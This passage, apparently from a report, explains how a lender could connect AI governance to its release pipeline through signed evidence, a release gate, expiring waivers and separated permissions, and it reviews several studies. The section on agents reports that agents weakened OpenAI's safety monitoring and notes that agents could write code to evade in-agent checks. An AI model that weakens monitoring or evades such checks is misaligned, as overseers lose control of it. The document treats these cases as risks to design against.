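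    for each check the policy requires for this tier:
        result = evidence for this check
        if result is missing
           or its signature is invalid
           or the policy does not let that signer sign this check
           or it describes a different model, dataset or setting
           or it has expired:
            add "no valid result" to problems
        else if result is FAIL and no current waiver covers it:
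            add "check failed" to problems

    if the policy requires a person's approval
       and no authorised person has signed one for this exact version:
        add "approval missing" to problems

    if problems is empty: return RELEASE
    otherwise: return HOLD, problems
```

Most of these conditions come from Mukhopadhyay and Nalla. The pipeline compares digests to detect a result that describes a different model. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Each result includes the digests of everything the check used, so last Sunday's fairness result can't stand in for this Sunday's. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which covers AI agents, also ties evidence to one named version.

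The lender can still reuse the impact assessment until it expires after a year, because the assessment depends on the model's purpose and inputs, which haven't changed since March. If the committee changes the rules for one check, only that check needs a new result.

### Eight manipulations out of nine

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a prototype of such a gate and tried to get nine bad releases past it and two simpler gates:

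| Gate | What it requires | Bad releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the schedule | Every check that the pipeline chose to run has passed | 1 of 9 |
| Verifies signatures | Every required check has a signed pass, and the candidate names the current policy | 3 of 9 |
| Full gate | The signer, setting, versions and age of each result are also right | 8 of 9 |

The lender's old script worked like the first gate, promoting any candidate that had passed its blocking checks. The first gate accepted a failed privacy result that someone had changed to a pass, a robustness result signed by the model's own developers, and a high-risk system submitted under a lower tier. Verifying signatures caught only the changed result. The full gate checked nine results in less than half a millisecond, so it adds almost no delay.

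The researchers designed both the gate and the attacks, so the score mainly shows that the rules work as intended. They haven't connected the prototype to a model registry, and they assume that nobody has stolen a signing key.

All three gates let through a release that changed how a fairness test defined its groups. The policy didn't list that definition among the test's inputs, so the old result still looked valid. The same thing could happen to the lender if an engineer changed "younger" from under 30 to under 40 in a settings file that the policy didn't mention.

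Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then looked for the same fault in 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control (DVC), software that reruns a stage only when one of its listed inputs changes. Under that rule, DVC would have reused at least one outdated result in 3.3% of 38,083 commits, and at least once in 31% of the pipelines. Evaluation stages were the most exposed. The researchers checked 40 cases by hand and confirmed an unlisted input in 36, but the change to that input plausibly altered the result in only 14. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, so the rates may differ in companies.

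One affected pipeline estimates home values for property assessments in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 somebody changed a line in the script that calculates how evenly the model values different homes. The pipeline didn't list that script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old figures. The researchers found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers fixed the list in August 2024, and in none of the 141 commits after.

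Using software to list the imported code reduced the share of affected commits from 3.3% to 0.4% and raised the share of stages to rerun only slightly, from 16.6% to 18.4%. With one scoring model a week, the lender can more simply rerun every automated check and reuse only slow human work such as the impact assessment.

### A person's decision on version 31

Version 31's gap is within the 10-point limit but 3.6 points above the approved model's, so it needs a person's approval. The pipeline sends the evidence to the committee's delegate, who works for the chief risk officer. The delegate sees both gaps, the results for narrower age bands and the version that the pipeline would restore if the release went wrong. The delegate then signs an approval or a refusal, with reasons.

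If the delegate hasn't answered by noon on Monday, version 30 stays in service. A week's delay does little harm, but the model becomes less suitable as it ages, so the pipeline alerts the chief risk officer after four weeks without a release.

Research offers little help in choosing when to ask for approval. The open questions Nirujan and colleagues list include when to call on a person, who should review a case and how to settle disagreements.

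The approval covers only version 31. If version 32 has a gap of 7.7 points, the delegate will face almost the same question a week later. To avoid this, the committee could accept gaps of up to 8 points for three months. This would change the policy, so the committee has to sign it.

### Matching the approved model to the running one

The delegate's approval means little if the live servers run a different file from the one approved. The delegate therefore digitally signs a statement that contains version 31's digest. This signed statement is called an attestation. The delegate signs it with a private key that nobody else can use, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement was signed with that key and has not been altered since.

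Software-security specialists already have tools for linking attestations. With in-toto, the training step signs a statement naming the data and code it used, and the evaluation step signs one naming the model it tested. The statements form a chain from the repayment records to the approved file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far others can trust the record of a program's build. Sigstore provides tools for signing and verification. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla note that their evidence records fit the in-toto format.

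Model signing applies the same method to the weights. Before a live server loads a model, it calculates the file's digest and looks for an approval with the same digest. If an engineer has copied in a different file, the digests don't match and the server doesn't load it. The cut-off score needs the same protection, so the lender can sign one package containing the weights, cut-off score and other settings. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system that goes further by combining the digests of the data, scripts, settings and weights into a single code.

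*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that verifies Sigstore signatures and in-toto statements, scans the files for security problems, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. The gate produces a machine-readable record every time. But it checks signatures and statements only "when present", so the lender needs a policy for unsigned models, which should be to block them.

An attestation proves which key signed a statement about which file, but not that the statement is true. If a fairness test is badly chosen, its bad result can still have a valid signature. Attestation also works less well for the assistant, because the vendor's model stays on the vendor's servers. The lender can calculate digests for the prompt, the document index and the list of tools, but for the model it can record only the version name the vendor gives it.

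### Staged release and runtime limits

Version 31 starts deciding 5% of applications on Monday. At 1,000 applications a day, it makes about 100 decisions in two days. With 50 applicants in each age group, the measured gap in approval rates between the groups would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The lender can therefore use this stage to catch a crash or a collapse in approvals, but not to determine whether the model is unfair.

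The lender can get a better estimate by also running version 31 as a shadow release on the other 95%. With roughly 1,000 applicants in each group, the typical error falls to about 2 points.

A release should also have its monitoring alerts set before it goes live. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on machine-learning engineering, includes an example workflow in which the monitoring stage passes its alert thresholds to the governance gate. The gate then produces an evidence bundle, a final decision and a rollback target. At the lender, version 31 can't go live until each alert has a threshold and an owner, and the pipeline has confirmed that version 30, the rollback target, still loads.

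Runtime limits are enforced in the service that calls the model. If an applicant's income is far beyond anything in the training data, the service sends the application to an underwriter. If the daily approval rate falls below 35% or rises above 55%, it sends every application to an underwriter. These limits are crude, but they take effect without anyone needing to read an alert.

### A file that an auditor can read

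The evidence record is more useful to an auditor in a format that other organisations' software can read. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a NIST format for describing security controls and the results of testing them. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) adapts it to AI. An OSCAL control specifies what to measure and the acceptable limit. Software calculates the measure, records it as an observation, and then records a finding of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". If the finding is "not satisfied", the software also creates a description of the risk and a task to fix it.

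Version 31's file on Sunday night would contain entries like these:

| Part of the file | Approval gap | Increase since the committee's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Control | At most 10 points | More than 3 points requires a signed approval |
| Observation | 7.6 points | 3.6 points, no approval yet |
| Finding | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Risk | None | Larger gap for younger applicants |
| Task | None | Delegate to decide by noon on Monday |

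If a check fails, the software in that design can log the failure, send a warning or halt the pipeline. When it halts the pipeline, it does so at the first failing control, so later checks may never run and an engineer could fix one problem and then find another. The lender's rule collects every problem first. The designers tested their software on two AI systems in categories that the AI Act treats as high-risk.

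An auditor could load the file, compare the results with the limits and verify the signatures without an engineer's help, although the file's format doesn't make the limits themselves any better. Nweke and Yeng's design also exports its evidence to OSCAL. Muhammad and colleagues showed that one bundle of evidence can support assessments under several sets of rules, which should save the lender from assembling a new file for each regulator.

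### Waivers that expire

Nine weeks later, version 40 has a gap of 10.4 points. The model in service now has a gap of 11.2 points on the same test data, so blocking version 40 would keep the less fair model in use. To release version 40, the engineers request a waiver, which only the committee's delegate can grant. The delegate signs a statement listing the check, the version, the reason and a safeguard. In this case, the safeguard is that an underwriter reviews every refusal of a younger applicant.

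The waiver lasts 14 days. Its expiry has to affect the live model as well as future releases, because version 40 will already be in service. If no compliant model has replaced version 40 by then, the scoring service stops using it and sends applications to underwriters. The cost of manual underwriting gives everyone a reason to fix the problem before the waiver expires.

Waivers can easily become routine. *Compliance at the Speed of Code*, a commentator's blog post, warns that exceptions "pile up quietly". In VirtusLab's guide, logging every exception and following it up within 48 hours is expected practice but not a requirement. Both sources are practitioners' advice, so they don't show how common the problem is.

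The lender can count its waivers from the signed statements. Each month the committee sees how many are open, what share of releases needed one, which checks they covered and how many the delegate renewed. A second renewal needs the whole committee's approval. If the lender grants nine waivers for the approval gap in a year of 52 releases, either the limit is too strict or the model has a lasting problem, and the committee should find out which.

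A waiver can't replace a missing result, because without that result the delegate wouldn't know what risk the lender was accepting. It also doesn't remove legal duties. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a version outside the documented limits could still need a new assessment, even with a waiver.

### Who owns the rules and the keys

The gate keeps governance independent only if the engineers who want a release can't change the rules for it. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that an organisation protects its policy, signing keys and gate software. The lender can do so by dividing the permissions:

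| Item | Release team | Governance team | System administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and training code | Change | Read | Read |
| Policy files and limits | Read and propose changes | Change, with two people's approval | Read |
| Approval and waiver keys | No access | Sign | Maintain the system that stores them, without signing |
| Fairness test and its data | Read the code | Change | Store |
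| Gate software | Read | Approve changes | Install approved changes |

The governance team, made up of the committee's staff, keeps the policy files in its own code repository, and the pipeline fetches the current version each time it runs. This prevents an engineer from loosening a limit in the same commit that would otherwise exceed it. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* recommends separating policy, evidence and execution in a similar way, so that the same software can apply different policies. The committee can then change a limit without asking an engineer to rewrite the gate.

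The governance team also owns the fairness test and its data, and the program that runs the test signs the results with a key that the engineers can't use. The engineers can't avoid the test by releasing a model through another route either, because the live servers load only signed models.

The engineers can still roll back to an earlier approved model or switch the model off at any time without anyone's approval.

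An administrator could still replace the gate with a program that approves everything. To make this harder to hide, the lender can send a copy of every gate decision and software change to storage that its administrators can't edit. The governance team can also test the gate without reading its code, by submitting a model with a known 15-point gap once a month and checking that the pipeline blocks it. A small lender might need an outside hosting company to hold some of these permissions.

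### Agents that choose their own actions

AI agents can now do some of the engineers' work in a pipeline. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes agents that interpret failed tests, judge canary releases and roll back faulty ones. A policy engine checks each proposed action against fixed limits, such as a ban on releasing software with a critical security flaw. If the agent's confidence is too low or the program hits an error, a person must decide. A log records the model version, policy version, proposed action, confidence, final action and whether a person overrode the agent.

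Agents in this design start by making recommendations and gain freedom in stages. The first promotion requires 85% accuracy over 30 decisions, and the last requires a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. Both samples are small, so an agent that is right only 75% of the time still has about a 10% chance of earning the first promotion, and one that breaks a policy in 1% of deployments has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation. The paper describes its case-study results as anonymised or simulated, so they are weak evidence that the stages are safe.

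According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Automated agents therefore need the same limits as engineers and shouldn't be able to edit policy files, use approval keys or change the monitoring.

Agents also need checks while they run. A release gate works fairly well for the scoring model, which only produces a score. But if the lender let its assistant read applicants' files, search documents and send emails, the language model would choose which tools to use and in what order. No question bank can cover every sequence, because an agent with six tools can combine them into about 1.7 million different eight-step sequences, even before counting what it might write at each step.

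Kaptein and colleagues argue that many violations depend on the sequence of actions. The assistant may have good reason to open one applicant's file and good reason to email another applicant, but doing the first and then the second could disclose private data. Ordinary access control permits both actions because it doesn't take earlier steps into account. A filter that checks the email's wording may not flag it. Checks inside the agent's code are also unreliable if the agent can write code that avoids them.

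Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose a policy engine outside the agent. Before each action, the engine calculates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation. The lender could then allow the action, block it or ask a person. The engine has to cover all of an organisation's agents together. In one of their examples, an agent that advises on confidential deals delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each stays within its own permissions, but together they breach the barrier between the two departments.

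The proposal is conceptual, includes no experiments, and lists risk calibration as an open problem. The lender could start with fixed rules that need no probabilities. For example, once the assistant opens an applicant's file, it can message only that applicant until the conversation ends. If the policy engine goes offline, the assistant loses its tools and can only explain decisions, which is all it did when the committee first approved it.

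## Results and objections where integration has been tried

Nobody seems to have published a trial of a complete pipeline like the lender's new one. Companies and researchers have tried parts of it, and have mostly reported how much checking those parts did or what people thought of them. These results don't show whether the released systems caused less harm.

### An audit catalogue at a health-insurance supplier

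For *Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering*, Helmer, Martens and colleagues (2024) worked with a company that builds and runs software for German health insurers. The company had more than 1,500 employees and already took its machine-learning projects through seven stages, from first idea to production. The team, managers or customers could end a disappointing project at a quality gate between stages.

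The researchers started from a catalogue that Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, had written mainly for auditing existing AI systems. It contained 242 requirements on matters such as fairness, human control and data protection. They judged all of them relevant to the company. With experienced company staff, they turned the requirements into development tasks, assigned each to a stage and merged similar ones, which left 82 tasks.

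They then rewrote the tasks as questions. "Analyse your training data for bias" became a question about whether bias could be a problem in the data and, if so, what the team should do. The team answers in a decision record, a form with fields for the people involved, the arguments for and against, the methods used and the decision.

Two newly started projects tried the records. During a design sprint, one team realised that its planned software would reach the third of four levels of autonomy and leave people with limited control. The team discussed the dangers, and its decisions influenced the proposed architecture while changes were still easy to make. This result is useful, but it is one anecdote. Neither project had reached production or an audit, and the researchers reported nothing on incidents, delay or cost.

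The company's gates also differ from the lender's in that they separate the stages of a project. They could have improved the scoring model before launch, but they wouldn't check each Sunday's new version.

The company, BITMARCK, has since put the method at the centre of its AI quality management. *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team piloted it with close support before others followed. A checklist now sets minimum requirements for moving to the next stage, including how complete the documents must be and how well the system must score on quality measures.

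One BITMARCK data scientist recalled that the records took an enormous amount of work at first, because many questions were new and some had no obvious link to the project. The next stage was easier because most answers built on earlier ones. Fink and colleagues call the method effective, but the chapter on BITMARCK, which a company data scientist wrote, contains no before-and-after figures.

### Prompts inside the notebook

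*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) reports that only one of 50 model cards sampled from popular models on Hugging Face discussed ethics or bias. The researchers then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists often combine code, results and notes. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and points out empty sections when the user exports the card.

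Researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had experience with computational notebooks, eight of whom were randomly chosen to use it. Each participant had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation. Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race, and nobody in the other group did. One of those three had DocML only at the end of the second task because of a technical fault.

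Even with that person included, the difference could easily be luck. If three of the 16 would have raised ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML group 10% of the time.

DocML didn't help people find mistakes. The researchers planted three inconsistencies between the model card and the notebook. The eight people using DocML fixed nine of a possible 24, and the eight without it fixed ten. Six of the DocML users kept the model card consistent with the notebook's notes, compared with two in the other group, but this is largely because the add-on keeps both in one place.

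Bhat and colleagues didn't think they could feasibly observe developers using the add-on over a long period, so nobody knows whether people still read the prompts after a few months. Nadia Nahar, one of the researchers, later led the study of project teams that mostly ignored their governance templates. Those templates were separate documents, so prompts inside the notebook might still work better. Nirujan and colleagues cite DocML as an example of documentation built into developers' tools, but they don't report a longer trial.

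### Cloudflare's automated reviewer

The largest numbers come from Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* (Reimann, August 2026) describes the Codex, a collection of more than 60 standards documents. Each statement in the Codex uses SHOULD for a recommendation or MUST for a requirement, and an owner for each subject area gives final approval to new documents.

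An AI reviewer checks proposed changes against these statements. Its findings are only advisory until Cloudflare, in a separate step, promotes a document from "approved" to "enforced". After that, breaking a MUST rule can block a change. The lender could introduce its 10-point limit the same way, running it as an advisory check for two months to see how often releases fail it before letting it block them.

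In about four months, the reviewer flagged nearly 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or 7%. Reimann's introduction describes these 16,000 as blocked merges, but fewer changes may have been stopped, because the reviewer sometimes withholds approval without blocking the change, and one change can contain several violations.

These figures show that a company can enforce written standards on a large scale, but not how often the reviewer was right. Reimann doesn't report a false-alarm rate, the number of overrides or any effect on incidents. If one in ten of the withheld approvals was a mistake, engineers dealt with about 1,600 needless objections. Even a fall in incidents would be hard to attribute to the Codex alone, because Cloudflare (2026) had credited both the Codex and other new tools in May with making its network safer to change.

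Engineers complained about the delay. A review usually takes a couple of minutes, and fixing the problems it finds means another review. Cloudflare responded by moving mechanical rules for one programming language into a linter, a conventional program that checks code against fixed rules in milliseconds. It also let engineers run the AI reviewer on their own computers before submitting a change. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* sensibly concludes that not every rule should block a change.

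Similar reviewers have assessed almost 600 technical designs and more than 200 incident reports. This work mostly concerns engineering, such as whether a team has documented an interface, rather than whether an AI system treats people fairly. But Cloudflare's compliance and trust-and-safety teams are starting to add their own standards, which would bring the Codex closer to AI governance.

### Microsoft's design for runtime enforcement

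Microsoft also outlined an architecture for enforcing written policy automatically. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement*, published the same month, describes its four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. Policies set requirements and risk classes, and controls apply them while the system runs. Monitoring records what happens, and audits turn those records into evidence.

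A gateway between agents and their tools can check identities, limit use and keep logs without changes to the agent's code. Developers can also place checkpoints on an agent's inputs, model calls, tool use and outputs, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes related tools, including RAMPART, which turns the findings of red teams (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) into repeatable tests. The lender could similarly add every confirmed wrong explanation to the assistant's question bank, so that the same fault couldn't return unnoticed.

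InfoQ's report describes the design but gives no figures on blocked actions, incidents, delay or cost. Microsoft sells many of the components, and Anthony Bartolo, who promotes its cloud services, wrote that "Your AI policy is not governance until production can prove it." By that standard, the architecture still needs results from production.

### What security checks have achieved

Security checks in software pipelines are probably the closest precedent for AI governance checks, since both interrupt busy engineers over a risk that may never materialise. There is much more data on security checks, although most of it is correlational.

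Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied about 146,000 packages on npm, a public collection of reusable JavaScript code. An automated tool scored each project's security practices. Projects with higher scores tended to have fewer open vulnerabilities and to be quicker to update the outside packages they depended on. Both results held among projects matched on characteristics such as age, size and popularity. This kind of matching can't fully rule out the possibility that careful maintainers both adopt more practices and write safer code.

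The results for fixing known vulnerabilities were less clear. One analysis linked higher scores to faster fixes, but the matched comparison suggested that project type influenced the direction of the effect.

Zahan also led an earlier study of 2,422 packages, which found that projects with better practices had more vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams attribute that result to a small sample and incomplete vulnerability data. Projects with better practices may also find more vulnerabilities because they look harder for them, a problem that would affect any study of AI incidents too.

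The npm study offers only limited evidence about pipeline gates. The researchers left out the measure of whether a project runs automated tests because it took too much computing power. They included code scanning, but it wasn't among the four practices with the strongest associations: code review, active maintenance, pinning dependencies to exact versions, and branch protection, which restricts who can change the main copy of the code and how. Branch protection is a kind of gate, so its inclusion is mildly encouraging, although the direction of these associations varied between outcomes.

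*What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a newer study of construction software, has the same limitation. It reports associations between how projects are set up and their vulnerable dependencies, but not the effects of maintenance practices.

Wadhams, Reinhold and Izurieta (2026), in *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration*, name false alarms and poor pipeline support as obstacles to adopting code scanners. They built a process that runs scanners inside the pipeline, and they report better security awareness and faster responses, but also a learning curve and some disruption to work. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on the same process, adds unclear output, slow set-up and manual effort to these obstacles.

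Better filtering can help. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes using language models to review a scanner's warnings. On a standard set of test programs, the system cut false alarms from 560 to 64 and raised the share of correct warnings from 69.5% to 95.1%. Those figures imply that it also discarded a few dozen of the nearly 1,300 real vulnerabilities the scanner had found. That loss may be acceptable if developers would otherwise ignore the warnings, but a lender filtering fairness alerts would want to know which valid alerts the filter had discarded.

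Vulnerabilities may go unfixed even after they are found. Zahan and Williams cite industry figures showing that the average time to fix vulnerable dependencies rose from under 25 days in 2017 to over 400 by 2024, as software grew more complex and teams lacked resources. Figures on how often developers bypass security checks are hard to find, so the security precedent is little help in predicting how often engineers would bypass a governance gate.

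### Whether integration becomes box-ticking

A team that has to pass a check may focus on passing it and neglect the problem behind it. Fink and colleagues warn that if a team at BITMARCK fills in its decision records just before a stage ends, it may use them to justify choices it has already made, because taking the questions seriously could mean rebuilding the system and missing a deadline.

Numerical checks have the same weakness. Suppose the lender's model approves 50% of older applicants and 38% of younger ones, so the 12-point gap exceeds the 10-point limit. The engineers could make the model pass by refusing more older applicants until that group's approval rate fell to 47%. The gap would be 9 points, but no younger applicant would be better off. The committee could prevent this by requiring a person to sign off on the model whenever either group's rate falls sharply, though the engineers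 might find another way around the limit.

BITMARCK advises answering the questions early and having somebody from outside the team guide the discussion. This advice is based on its own projects, and nobody has tested it against an alternative. Defenders of integration can also point out that separate paperwork invites box-ticking too, as Nahar's study showed, but that doesn't mean a gate does better.

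A related worry is that people stop thinking once they see that a check has passed. The trials at BITMARCK and with DocML provide a little evidence against this, since some participants thought about risks they might otherwise have missed. But participants in both trials were asked to write answers to open questions, which an automated pass doesn't involve. The evidence therefore supports keeping such questions in the process more than it supports relying on automated results. The lender could, for example, ask the committee's delegate to comment on the figures for each age band before the pipeline shows whether the model passed.

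### Small teams, old rules and reliance on engineers

A small company would find it harder to copy BITMARCK, which now has more than 1,900 employees and had help from a research institute, or Cloudflare, which built its reviewers on its own platform. If three people spent an hour on each of BITMARCK's 82 tasks, the work would take 246 hours, or about a week for a lender's entire team of six engineers. The npm study also somewhat supports this objection, because larger projects with more contributors fixed vulnerable dependencies sooner.

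The extra work can shrink with practice, as the BITMARCK data scientist found, though that is one person's account. The company also expects to drop some decision records where it can set one standard process for every team. It has replaced most free text in its data documentation with tables and tick boxes, which saves time but could make it easier to fill in the form without thinking.

Rules can also go out of date when laws, data or models change, as Nirujan and colleagues point out. When a limit becomes too strict, it blocks good releases and engineers complain until somebody reviews it, but nobody has a reason to review a limit that has become too lenient, because it blocks nothing. Cloudflare gives every subject area an owner and every statement a permanent identifier, so staff can track a rule and its exceptions over time. This is a reasonable design, but Reimann doesn't report how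 often owners revise or retire a rule. The lender could require owners to review recent results and renew each limit every year.

Governance staff may also come to depend on engineers to explain what the rules do. At Cloudflare, people write standards in ordinary English, and an AI agent extracts the statements that the reviewer uses. A compliance team could write its own rules this way, but somebody would still have to check the extraction, and Reimann gives no figures for its accuracy. The lender's monthly test with a deliberately unfair model would let its committee check the gate directly. Like the replies about outdated rules, this reply is based on how the systems are designed and has not been tested in a trial.

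### The comparison that nobody has made

No study compares incidents, delay and cost before and after companies connect AI governance to their pipelines. Nirujan and colleagues found that long-term trials in production are rare. The company accounts lack a baseline.

Comparing incidents before and after a company adds a gate could mislead. Companies may tighten their checks after an unusually bad year, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway. Researchers could account for this by introducing the gate to many teams in random order and using the teams still waiting as a comparison. Better monitoring also finds more incidents, so a company could look worse as it became safer. To avoid this, researchers would need to look for harm in the same way throughout the study.

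| Outcome | What to measure | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Wrong or unfair decisions that independent reviewers find in random samples | Counting only what the new monitoring catches |
| Delay | Time from a finished candidate to its release | Leaving out releases that teams abandoned |
| Cost | Hours worked by engineers and governance staff, plus computing | Counting only the price of the software |
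| Workarounds | Waivers, overrides and changes that reached users by another route | Relying on the gate's own log |

The study would have to be large. If 1.6% of releases caused an incident, as in the FCA's sample, researchers would need about 2,900 releases with the gate and 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8% at the usual 5% significance level. The lender would take 56 years to produce each set. A hundred lenders releasing weekly would take 29 weeks per set, or somewhat longer in practice because successive models from one lender tend to share the same faults.

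Cloudflare could run a smaller version now. It already decides when each standard changes from advisory to enforced, so it could delay enforcement for a random selection of standards and compare them with the rest on how often engineers break them, how long changes take and how many related incidents follow.
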